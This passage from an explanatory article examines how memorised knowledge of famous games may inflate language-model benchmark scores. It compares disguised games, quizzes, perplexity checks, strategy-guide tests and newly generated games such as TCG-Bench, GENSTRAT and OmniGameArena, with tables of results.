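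| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% (95%) | 77.9% (54%) | 83.5% (74%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% (59%) | 97.1% (58%) | 95.3% (86%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% (100%) | 98.6% (63%) | 72.1% (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% (92%) | 99.1% (26%) | 70.3% (19%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% (91%) | 93.7% (28%) | 95.9% (76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% (58%) | 99.5% (44%) | 99.1% (71%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% (83%) | 99.5% (41%) | 100% (76%) |
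| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% (99%) | 100% (83%) | 100% (98%) |

With new symbols, every model stayed within three percentage points of its original score. In the sum-to-15 game, every model did at least as well as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý think this is because the number grid, called a magic square, is itself a well-known puzzle. If so, the sum-to-15 game was also familiar to the models.

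Overall, the scores changed little, but some models did much worse on particular disguises. On the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite dropped 25 points and Qwen dropped 23. On the sum-to-30 game, GPT-5 nano dropped about 10 points and GPT-OSS about 12. No disguise caused trouble for all the models, and the strongest models' scores hardly dropped.

The researchers found similar stability in Nim, in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. Their disguises included dimming light bulbs and helping characters escape from danger. In another version, players added stones until the piles reached a target size. That version had the largest effect, but GPT-OSS's score fell only from 98.0% to 91.7%. The strongest models played almost perfectly in every version.

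### General skill, or recall after translation?

A model could do well in the river story by working out good jumps from the rules. It could also recognize the story as tic-tac-toe, recall how to play it, and translate the answer back. Both approaches produce the same move, so a stable score doesn't show which one the model used.

Rada and Lisý think that recall can't be the whole explanation. If the models depended on recognising the game, they should play worse when they don't recognise it. Yet Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries for the sum-to-30 game and still made 99.1% of its moves correctly. This is reasonable evidence, but as the researchers acknowledge, a model can use a familiar structure without naming it. Gemini also named the game only somewhat less often in the river story (19%) but played much worse there, so naming the game is a poor indicator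 of how well it played.

The amount of reasoning supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used about 2,200 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 8,800 in the river story. GPT-5.4 went from about 800 to 3,600. The models may have used the extra tokens to translate the story, to check possible moves, or both. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a model can examine many possible continuations in a few thousand tokens. General skill is therefore a plausible explanation here, even for a model that has also memorised the strategy.

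That explanation doesn't extend easily to larger games. Connect Four has a known winning strategy for the first player, but too many positions for anyone to check them all. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes, and they lost all thirty, even though they had been almost perfect at tic-tac-toe. The stable scores in small games may show only that these models can solve small games.

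In an adventure game, reasoning can't replace recall in the same way, because the rules don't reveal where things are. Suppose a tester renamed every town, character and item in Pokémon Red but kept the map. A model that recognised the game could still recall where to find a drink for the guards, while one that didn't would have to search for it, however well it reasoned. The fan-made Pokémon games have new maps, so recognising the series helps much less there.

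A drop in score is also ambiguous, because disguising a game can make it harder to follow. As a useful check on this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the formal rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, and asked models to give the exact state of the game after five moves.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 73.4% | 38.9% |
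| Random strings of letters and digits | 64.3% | 7.9% |
| Numbered labels such as "term1" | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Unrelated English words | 52.3% | 1.4% |

All three replacements hide the original names. If the models had lost points only because they no longer recognised the games, the type of replacement should have made little difference. But Gemini lost 21 points with unrelated words and 9 with random strings. At least some of the larger drop must come from confusing vocabulary, such as a rule about a "forest" that has nothing to do with trees. Meaningful names can also help a model keep track of a game it has never seen. For both reasons, the drop in score after renaming doesn't measure inflation.

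The effect can be small, as it was in chess. With numbered labels instead of the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact chess position in 55% of cases, down from 65%. In checkers, its accuracy rose from 65% to 90% with the same change. Results for single games seem to vary a lot, so one disguised game is weak evidence either way. The task also required only following the rules, whereas remembered strategy would matter most for choosing good moves.

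Recognising a game doesn't guarantee that a model will use the textbook answer. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into thousands of short stories. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of stories about allies and 44% of stories about enemies. The models' choices varied just as much when they explicitly named the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stories described the outcomes in words and gave no numbers, so a model could reasonably think that betraying an ally has bad consequences that the textbook version leaves out. In that case, the story changed the game itself, and the models may not have failed to apply what they knew.

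Testers could also disguise a little-known game to estimate how much the disguise itself lowers scores. Suppose random names lowered the score by 9 points in a game that couldn't have been in the model's training data. If the score then fell by 20 points in a famous game of similar difficulty, that would suggest that roughly 9 points came from the disguise and about 11 from lost recall. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the famous game. If it does, recall can still raise its score in the disguised version, and the comparison will underestimate the effect of recall.

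## How can a tester find out what a model already knows about a game?

A tester learns little from renaming a famous game if the model still recognises it, so it helps to check what the model knows. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training corpus, but they can look for signs of what it contains in the model's answers, written reasoning and scores.

| Method | What the tester does | What a positive result shows |
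|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Asks about the game without letting the model play | The model can state facts about the game |
| Completion | Asks for a script, or for shuffled frames in order | The model can reproduce some of the game's content |
| Reading the reasoning | Looks for facts the game hasn't revealed yet | The model recalled something during play |
| Perplexity | Measures how well the model predicts a text | The text is easy for the model to predict |
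| Corpus search | Searches open training data for the game | Models trained on that corpus could have learned from the text |
| Guide test | Compares scores with and without a guide in the prompt | The guide contains something the model didn't know or didn't recall |

The first five methods test for knowledge or exposure, but a model may know something without using it, as the NetHack results showed. A positive result means that the model's score may be inflated, but doesn't show by how much.

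### Quizzing the model

A tester can quiz the model, as Ashok and colleagues did with questions about four Pokémon games, but sometimes a single question is enough. For *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose nine board, card and party games, including Hive and Santorini, that as far as they knew had no published strategy guides or forums about playing better. When they asked GPT-4, they found that it already knew the games and their rules.

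Asking GPT-4 questions didn't settle whether it had also learned strategy, because a model that gives good advice about Santorini may have read it or worked it out from the rules. Quizzes therefore work best with arbitrary facts, such as which shop has a vending machine on its roof. The tester can also put the questions to people who have never played and drop any question they guess correctly.

A quiz can also miss some of what a model has learned. A model may fail a question about a room but output the memorized solution when the game displays the room's description, because that wording is closer to its training text.

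*lmgame-Bench* asked five models a more open question: to describe World 1-1, the first level of Super Mario Bros., step by step. It then used Sentence-BERT to compare their answers with a fan wiki. This program represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Identical passages have a similarity of 1.

OpenAI's o3 came closest to the wiki, with a similarity of 0.753. But the real descriptions of World 1-1 and World 1-2 had a similarity of 0.845 to each other, so *lmgame-Bench* concludes that the models hadn't memorised the layout. Errors in o3's answer support this. For example, it put a hidden extra life on a staircase instead of just after the pipes.

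However, the two real descriptions probably also resemble each other in style, which makes 0.845 a demanding standard. A fairer test is to compare a model's description of one level with the real descriptions of both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's description of World 1-1 was closer to the real World 1-1 than to the real World 1-2 (0.679 to 0.560), but so was its description of World 1-2 (0.750 to 0.628). It may have written much the same general Mario text both times. The test doesn't clearly measure the models' knowledge of the levels.

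### Asking for a script

If a model can reproduce a long script that isn't in its prompt, it has very probably learned from that script or from detailed accounts of it. *lmgame-Bench* tested for this with the first two cases of Ace Attorney, a courtroom game. It asked 11 models to write each case's list of evidence and its cross-examinations, then measured how similar the results were to public fan transcripts.

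| Model | Similarity, first case | Similarity, second case | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.867 | 0.867 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.816 | 6 |
| o1 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 26 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.782 | 0.833 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.755 | 0.812 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.708 | 0.830 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.731 | 0.728 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.659 | 0.780 | 4 |
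| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.491 | 0.734 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.586 | 0.625 | 1 |

Any two Ace Attorney scripts have a good deal in common. The real scripts of these two cases have a similarity of 0.599, and most of the models scored well above that. o3's text for the first case was much closer to that case (0.863) than to the second (0.607), so it had evidently learned something specific to that case. But Sentence-BERT compares meaning rather than exact wording, so a model trained only on detailed plot summaries might also score well.

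Models that came closer to the scripts tended to score higher in the game, with some exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came slightly closer overall than o1 but scored 6 points to o1's 26.

### Did the link with scores really disappear?

To discourage recall, *lmgame-Bench* then made four changes to the prompt:

- It told the models to forget what they knew about the game.
- It asked them to explain the cause, evidence and effect behind each action.
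- It asked them to judge whether they were acting from memory or from reasoning.
- It replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and reworded the background and the main contradictions.

The table shows the correlation between similarity to the scripts and performance, before and after these changes. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is no relationship. Correlations with rank are negative because the best model has rank 1. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship.

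| Models and prompt | Correlation with game score | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models, original prompt | 0.773 (0.005) | −0.911 (0.0001) |
| 6 of these models, original prompt | 0.870 (0.024) | −0.943 (0.005) |
| Changed prompt | 0.617 (0.192) | −0.700 (0.120) |

The correlation with the score fell from 0.870 to 0.617, which is still substantial, although *lmgame-Bench* reports that it disappeared. The right comparison for the last row is the row above it, because the p-values in the last row match a sample of six models. A correlation of 0.617 would have had a p-value of about 0.04 with 11 models, below the usual 5% threshold. With only six, even the fall could easily be due to chance.

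The experiment would be stronger evidence of recall if the correlation had really vanished. It also doesn't show which of the four changes mattered. Hiding the names should make recall harder, but asking for more reasoning could change the rankings even if no model remembered anything.

As a further check, *lmgame-Bench* had o3 rate the models' reasoning. These ratings closely matched the new rankings, with a correlation of about −0.85, but o3 was one of the models being tested. Running the game once with only the names changed and once with only the extra reasoning would be more informative.

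### Putting frames in order

*lmgame-Bench* tested visual memory by shuffling the first ten frames of World 1-1 and asking six models to restore their order, 15 times each. The best models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about 30% accurate, compared with 10% for Llama 4 Maverick and 9% for random ordering. Most models placed the first and last frames fairly well but did badly on the middle ones.

A model may do well on this test without having seen the level before, because the scenery and the fact that Mario usually runs to the right are enough to put some frames in order. It may also do badly even if it has learned from a guide where the pits are, since it may not remember any pictures of the level.

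Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of −0.71 between rank and one measure of ordering (p = 0.11). *lmgame-Bench* concludes that visual contamination is negligible because the result wasn't statistically significant. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance, so a test this small could easily miss a real relationship.

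*lmgame-Bench* also deliberately ignored knowledge about what is already on the screen, such as the fact that a block with a question mark may contain a mushroom. Ignoring such facts is reasonable in a test of visual memory, but a model could learn them from a guide and use them in play.

### Why a huge number of positions isn't enough

*lmgame-Bench* didn't run these checks on Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban, because it considers overlap negligible in games with so many possible positions. But general advice, such as keeping the largest 2048 tile in a corner, can still help a model on a board that nobody has recorded.

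One of *lmgame-Bench*'s prompts for 2048 includes that tip, along with advice to think two or three moves ahead. Its writers evidently expected such advice to help. Including the tip also reduces score inflation, because it gives the tip to models that never learned it.

Another result suggests that general lessons may matter in new positions. *lmgame-Bench* gave models a memory containing their recent moves and lessons that o3 wrote about the game in progress. With this memory, GPT-4o's score in 2048 rose from 70.4 to 107.0, compared with 100.4 for random play. This is weak evidence because the lessons came from play rather than from the web, and the record of moves may explain most of the gain, since it could stop a model from repeating moves that do nothing.

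A model may have seen solutions to the test puzzles if they were already published, however large the game is. Sokoban allows an enormous number of levels, but a benchmark that reuses a few dozen well-known ones starts from positions that players have solved online. A tester should check where the levels come from for Sokoban, and whether general advice raises the score for 2048 and Tetris.

### Reading the model's reasoning

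Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A tester can list everything that the game and the prompt have revealed so far, then look for facts in the reasoning that aren't on the list.

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 122 text-adventure tasks, reports a clear example from Zork I. When the player's sword glowed blue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this as a sign of danger, "likely something from Zork lore (like a grue)". Grues are monsters that attack players in the dark, and none had come up in the game yet.

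An invented word like "grue" is strong evidence of prior knowledge because a model can't deduce it from common sense. A guess that a thirsty guard wants a drink would be much weaker evidence. Showing that a model knew something also doesn't show that the knowledge raised its score. Claude already had its lantern on, which it expected to keep grues away, so remembering them probably earned it no points at that moment.

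On its first move in Zork I, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning summary, "I know the classic walkthrough". Such a statement isn't proof, because a model can be wrong about what it remembers. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Zork walkthrough in 2023, it invented scenes. So the tester also has to check whether the model's subsequent moves match a real walkthrough.

Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on all 54 Jericho games, five times each. The table compares the average percentage of available points each model earned with the score from following a complete solution.

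| Player | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

In Gerrits's test of Zork I, which allowed up to 500 moves, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with about 75 of the 350 points, or 21%. Newer models have scored much higher. After 500 steps, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 100% and GPT-6 Astra 85.7%.

Cui and colleagues think the newest models certainly know a lot about these games, but differ from earlier ones mainly in recovering when something goes wrong. Older models would start a remembered sequence, then get stuck in a loop after dying or meeting something unexpected, whereas GPT-6 Astra continues and finishes the sequence. If this is right, better planning lets models score many more points from the same public walkthroughs, and inflation may have grown along with real ability.

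Some famous games are still hard for models. In Zork II, GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.0%, although following a walkthrough earns every point within 300 steps. The models may remember this game less well or find its solution harder to carry out, but a tester can't tell which from the scores.

### When the reasoning points away from recall

A model's reasoning can also be evidence that it worked something out. Cui and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra play Break-In, a less documented game, with the game's built-in hints turned off. A cockerel guarded a chicken coop. At step 177, the model connected the bird with a red hat, reasoning that "a rooster has a red comb that stands out". It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected the player character's head and let the character in.

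Cui and colleagues present this as reasoning rather than recall of a walkthrough. The 40-step delay supports their view, since a model following a remembered solution would probably have put on the hat sooner. But this is one puzzle in one run, and a model can also give a sensible reason for an answer it partly remembers.

A model's written output is an incomplete record of how it chose its move. Most developers of closed models don't show the full reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's statement about the walkthrough comes from a summary of its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Mentioning a fact like the grue is therefore good evidence that a model is using recall, but the absence of such facts is weak evidence that it isn't.

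### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can measure how well a model predicts a given passage. The usual measure is perplexity. For a passage of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

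If the model gives each correct token a probability of one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The perplexity is close to 1 for a passage that the model has memorized.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to check their own benchmark, *TMGBench*. It covers 144 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between two options. Each game has a classic version that gives the payoffs in a table, and five stories with the same payoffs written by GPT-4o, such as one about a small coffee shop facing a large chain.

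| Model | Perplexity of classic games | Perplexity of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.95 | 5.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 4.25 |
| Qwen 72B | 9.08 | 3.89 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the texts aren't unusually predictable and show no typical signs of contamination, though they acknowledge that subtle contamination is possible. The values make it unlikely that the models had memorised these passages word for word, but they provide little evidence of whether the models had learned about the games.

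Perplexity depends on how conventional a text is, as well as on whether the model has seen it. The stories had lower perplexity than the classic games for every model, although GPT-4o had only just written them. Ordinary prose is easier to predict than a table of payoffs, and a long story repeats its characters and choices. Without comparable texts that the models had definitely never seen, a tester can't say what perplexity to expect.

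Perplexity also measures how familiar a model is with the wording, while the score depends on the solution. A model that has read hundreds of explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma may know the solution even if it has never seen this version of the game. Wang and colleagues accept that models may know famous games better, but they don't count this as leakage because the knowledge didn't come from their own data. But in a test of reasoning, an answer recalled from a textbook earns the same points as one recalled from the benchmark's files.

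### Can a tester tell whether one page was in the training data?

Membership inference methods try to determine whether a model trained on a particular text. In the simplest version, the tester picks a perplexity threshold and labels any text below it as training data. Applied to the average perplexities in *TMGBench*, a threshold of 6 would label the newly written stories as training data but not the classic games, which is probably the reverse of the truth.

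Better methods correct for easily predicted prose, for example by comparing the text with a paraphrase or the model's perplexity with that of another model. There are still good reasons not to rely on them for a large model. A page that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave almost no trace in the model, as Carlini and colleagues' work on repeated passages suggests. If many players have described the same solution, the model may also find a new description predictable even though that page wasn't in its training data.

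It is also hard to check whether such a method works. A tester might compare guides written before a model's training ended with guides written afterwards. But the later guides may mention newer games and updates, so the method may only be detecting the guides' age.

Membership inference is also too narrow for game benchmarks, because a tester wants to know whether the model learned the solution from any page, not just a particular one. Proving that the model trained on one walkthrough would be useful, but if the tester can't prove it, the model could still have learned the solution from another page.

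### Searching an open corpus

If a model's training corpus is public, the tester can search it. Some open corpora have an index that lets a program count every occurrence of a phrase without reading the whole corpus. A distinctive word such as "grue" makes a good query, but "Red" or "Brown" would mostly return pages unrelated to the Pokémon games with those names. For those games, the tester could search for a town and a character together, such as Gravel Town and Professor Tim.

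The tester then has to read a sample of the search results, because a page that names the game may be anything from a shop's price list to a complete solution. Counting the pages with real advice for each of several games would show roughly how much more exposure one game had than another. Exact searches miss reworded advice, so Alrashed and colleagues used a fuzzy search to find Zork in the web corpus C4.

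A corpus search can show that a text was available for a model to learn from, but not that the model retained it. With a closed model, the tester also has to assume that its training corpus resembles the open ones. This assumption is unnecessary for a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo 3. A tester could count the pages in that corpus that contain each fact in a quiz, then check whether the model answers more accurately about facts that appear on more pages.

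### Testing whether a guide helps

Costarelli and colleagues proposed a test based on play instead of text. The tester gives the model a strategy guide in the prompt and measures how much its score improves. The guide should help less if the model already knows the strategy. To judge what counts as a small improvement, the tester repeats the test with a game the model certainly knows.

Suppose a model plays chess and a little-known board game, and its score in each is the percentage of games it wins. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes for the board game.

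| Game | Without guide | With guide | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
| Board game, outcome A | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Board game, outcome B | 40% | 44% | 4 points |

In outcome A, the guide raises the model's board game score by 19 points more than its chess score, which suggests that the strategy was new to the model. In outcome B, the two gains are almost the same, so the model may already have known the strategy. But a small gain could also mean that the guide was poor or that the model couldn't follow it.

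Phan and colleagues' hint booklets helped GPT-5 far more than DeepSeek R1, probably because DeepSeek was worse at using the hints. A smaller gain from hints therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model already knew more of them.

A tester can check whether a model is able to learn from a strategy guide by adding a newly invented game with its own guide. If that guide raises the model's score by 20 points, the model can evidently learn from a guide, so a gain of only 4 points from the board game's guide more likely means that it already knew the strategy. This assumes that the two guides are equally useful.

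The starting scores matter too. If the model already wins 90% of its chess games, no guide can add more than 10 points. Suppose a guide raises the win rate from 90% to 93% in chess and from 40% to 58% in the board game. The gains are 3 and 18 points, but in both games the guide removed 30% of the failures. Whether the guide helped more in the board game depends on how the tester measures improvement, so it is best to choose games with similar starting scores.

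The guide test measures how much of its training a model can use in a game. This is an advantage, because only knowledge that a model uses can inflate its score. GPT-5's large gain came in games that people have discussed for decades. It may have trained on many of the same hints, but it evidently couldn't recall enough of them while playing.

### What existing experiments with guides can show

Costarelli and colleagues described the test as future work but didn't run it. Several other experiments are similar because they compare play with and without extra information. Phan and colleagues used hint booklets and Gerrits used the Zork manual, but neither compared familiar games with unfamiliar ones.

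Cui and colleagues report a similar comparison for TextWorld, which generates cooking adventures. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the kinds of information that other benchmarks put in their prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None of these | 18% |
| The forms that commands can take | 32% |
| Forms of commands and facts about how the game world works | 28% |
| A list of the actions possible at each step | 39% |

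Any player can see the forms of commands by typing "help", and giving them to Qwen3-8B at the start nearly doubled its score. So even though TextWorld's code is public, the model apparently couldn't recall the forms well enough on its own. The longer prompts with facts about the game world did no better than the one with command forms alone. A list of possible actions is a different kind of aid, because it changes with every step and no public guide could supply it.

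Testers could use the same approach to check *lmgame-Bench*'s claim about 2048. They would run each model with and without the strategy tips in the prompt, then do the same for a new sliding-tile game that needs different advice. If tips helped much less in 2048 than in the new game, the models probably already knew the 2048 tips, even though they had never seen the boards.

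## Do obscure or newly made games remove the overlap?

Because it is hard to establish what a model already knows about a famous game, many testers use a game that few people have written about or make a new one. An obscure game reduces the overlap but rarely removes it. A new game removes it, at least until someone publishes the game, but a model can still use what people have written about similar games.

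### An idea from the early 1990s

Barney Pell, a researcher at Cambridge, had a similar worry about the chess programs of his time. Their programmers had worked out which features of a position matter and built that analysis in. Pell argued in *METAGAME* (1992) that a program's wins were therefore no evidence that the program, rather than its programmer, was doing anything interesting.

Pell proposed tournaments in which programs receive the rules of new games and play them without human help. A publicly available program would generate the games. If people designed the games instead, they could check that the games were worth playing, but entrants would have to guess what the designers might invent. The generator Pell describes in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* covers a class of games that includes chess, shogi and checkers.

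The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, follows the same principle. The aim is a program that learns to play a wide variety of games from only a description of their rules (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*).

In these contests, human analysis could reach a program only through its programmers, who didn't know which games would be played. At most, they could give the program general advice, such as preferring positions with more available moves. A language model also learns from what everyone else has written, and using a new game excludes only the writing about that game.

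### GameBench's rule for choosing obscure games

For GameBench, published in 2024, Costarelli and colleagues looked for existing games with little written strategy. They excluded any game that had a published strategy guide or an online forum dedicated to playing it better. The nine games they chose were Air, Land, Sea; Arctic Scavengers; Are You the Traitor?; Codenames; Hive; Pit; Santorini; Two Rooms and a Boom; and Sea Battle.

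Some of these games, such as Codenames, Hive and Santorini, are popular, and people discuss tactics for them on general board-game sites, blogs and Reddit. The rule allows this because none of those places is a forum dedicated to one game, but a web crawler can still collect the discussions. The rule also allows writing about how to play. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 knew the games' rules, but the harness supplied them anyway.

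Costarelli and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They also tested GPT-4 with a planning method that simulates future moves. They gave each player a rating, *β*, from which anyone can calculate the chance that player *i* beats player *j*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*βᵢ*) / (exp(*βᵢ*) + exp(*βⱼ*))

| Player | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 |
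| GPT-4, step by step | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 with planning | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 |
| Random moves | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 |

By this formula, the human would beat the best model about 83% of the time. But the human was one of the benchmark's designers (joined by a friend for Codenames), so the rating is weak evidence of how ordinary players would do. Costarelli and colleagues attribute GPT-4's last place mostly to Sea Battle, and say that leaving out that game changes the results significantly.

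These results can't show whether the selection rule worked, because scores this close to chance can't have been inflated much, as with NetHack. The guide test that Costarelli and colleagues proposed might have answered that question.

### A public engine with private cards

Alrashed and colleagues designed a new game instead. In TCG-Bench, two players each start with 10 life points and try to reduce the other's to zero. Champions are cards that stay on the table and attack, spells have a single effect, and tricks respond to what the opponent does. Anyone can download the engine, which contains the turn structure, card types and winning conditions, but the 30 cards used in the official test are private.

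The opponent is a simple program. For each legal move, it simulates *k* games to the end with random play, then chooses the move that won most often. Raising *k* makes it stronger, so the testers can keep the benchmark difficult as models improve. Alrashed and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 42,000 games.

| Simulated games per move (*k*) | Models' average win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
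| 2 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

Even against the weakest opponent, the best model, Grok 3 Mini, won only 53.4% of its games. Part of the difficulty was the answer format, which required a model to put its move between two markers. If it didn't, the harness played a random legal move. When the researchers instead accepted the last legal move anywhere in the answer, Qwen3-235B's win rate against the *k* = 2 opponent rose from about 20% to 33%. A new game prevents models from using remembered solutions, but its scores can still be misleading for other reasons, such as the answer format.

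If the private cards leak, Alrashed and colleagues plan to replace them and keep the engine. They expect scores from before and after the change to remain comparable, but their own results make this doubtful. Against the *k* = 2 opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 19% of its games with the open set of cards they also published, compared with 33% with the private set. They take the difference as a sign that the two sets don't overlap, but it also shows that new cards can change the difficulty a lot. The testers would therefore have to run the old models again after replacing the cards.

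New cards also wouldn't remove what a model had learned about the engine. Alrashed and colleagues criticise benchmarks that only vary the details of a known game, because the best strategies stay the same. They support this with their training experiment, in which examples of expert play raised a small model's win rate. The same criticism would apply to their own game if people published advice about it, since some of that advice would hold for any set of cards.

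### Fifty betting games from a generator

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) returns to Pell's idea of a game generator, this time for two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. The generator varies the deck, the hand size, the betting order, auctions, chances to peek at the opponent's cards, and how hands are scored at the end.

In one of these games, the deck has eight cards, and each player has three cards and 10 chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. An experienced poker player would understand every part of this game, but couldn't look up how to play it well.

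The generator rejects games that run too long or favour one seat too much. Of 12,351 candidates, it accepted 2,000, from which the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice and swapped seats in between, so that neither gained from better cards. The researchers estimated each model's strength from the chips it won:

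margin = (strength of model *i*) − (strength of model *j*) + chance

The strengths add up to zero, so a positive number means better than average. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 chips per game, just ahead of GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63). Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. The order at the top is uncertain, partly because the three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, each faced only three to five opponents.

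For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate perfect play, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Ten models played against it. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In the games where the researchers could check each decision separately, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's choices lost nothing compared with perfect play.

This is strong evidence that leading models can play small card games very well without having read about them, so a high score in a famous game of similar size doesn't have to come from recall. The result doesn't extend to the hardest games in the set, most of which are too large to solve.

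### Twelve games built from scratch

For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 games that a model has to play by looking at the screen. They made the games with Unreal Engine 5, which is widely used for commercial games. Seven of the 12 are for one player, three have two players compete and two have them cooperate. In one, the agent runs an obstacle course, and in another, LastStand, it has to stay on a platform while the tiles fall away.

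Before releasing the games, the researchers ran a web-exposure audit. They searched online for the games' names, task descriptions, rules and scoring events to make sure none were already public. They then showed a model, such as Gemini, screenshots of the new games and of games from three older benchmarks, and asked it to name each game and describe how it works.

| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described correctly |
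|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The model's 0% score for naming the new games is reassuring but unsurprising, since the games had never had public names. It still identified the mechanics of 50% of them. Because the games were new, it could not have memorised their rules, and must have worked out the mechanics from the pictures and its knowledge of similar games. Lin and colleagues instead treat the 50% as reduced leakage of memorised rules. Some of the 100% scores on older benchmarks may also come partly from what the pictures show, and not only from memory.

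Lin and colleagues then tested ten general models and two programs trained specifically to play games. The game paused while each model generated its response. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in four of the seven single-player games, Claude Opus 4.6 did best at finding hidden triggers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at shooting monsters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scores in the two cooperative games were only 0.368 and 0.184.

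NitroGen, one of the specialised programs, trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games but scored no higher than 0.12 in any single-player game. Lin and colleagues conclude that their games are well outside what such programs have learned. This is plausible, but NitroGen also chooses its actions from a single frame, which would handicap it in any game that requires memory.

### Does overlap change the ranking, or only the scores?

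Many people use benchmarks only to rank models. If overlap raised every model's score equally, the ranking would still be correct. The table uses invented numbers to show three possibilities for four models.

| Model | Score without overlap | All models gain 10 points | Stronger models gain more | Gains unrelated to strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 52 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
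| C | 30 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 25 | 22 |

In the third column, the scores are too high but the differences between models are right. In the fourth, the order is right but model A's lead over D has grown from 30 points to 45. A weaker model overtakes a stronger one only in the last column.

The fourth column may often be the most realistic, since the weaker models scored lower on the Pokémon quiz and gained less from hints in the text adventures. However, neither result measures inflation. Two models of similar strength can also easily differ in how much they have memorized about a given game.

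Shadarevian and colleagues offer the best data on how stable a ranking is across new games. They used the results from the 50 games to predict each model's strength in ten new games from the same generator. They also tested the models on ten generated card games without betting. The table ranks the ten models that played in all three sets. The last column shows their order on LMArena, a general leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

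| Model | 50 games | Fresh games | No betting | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
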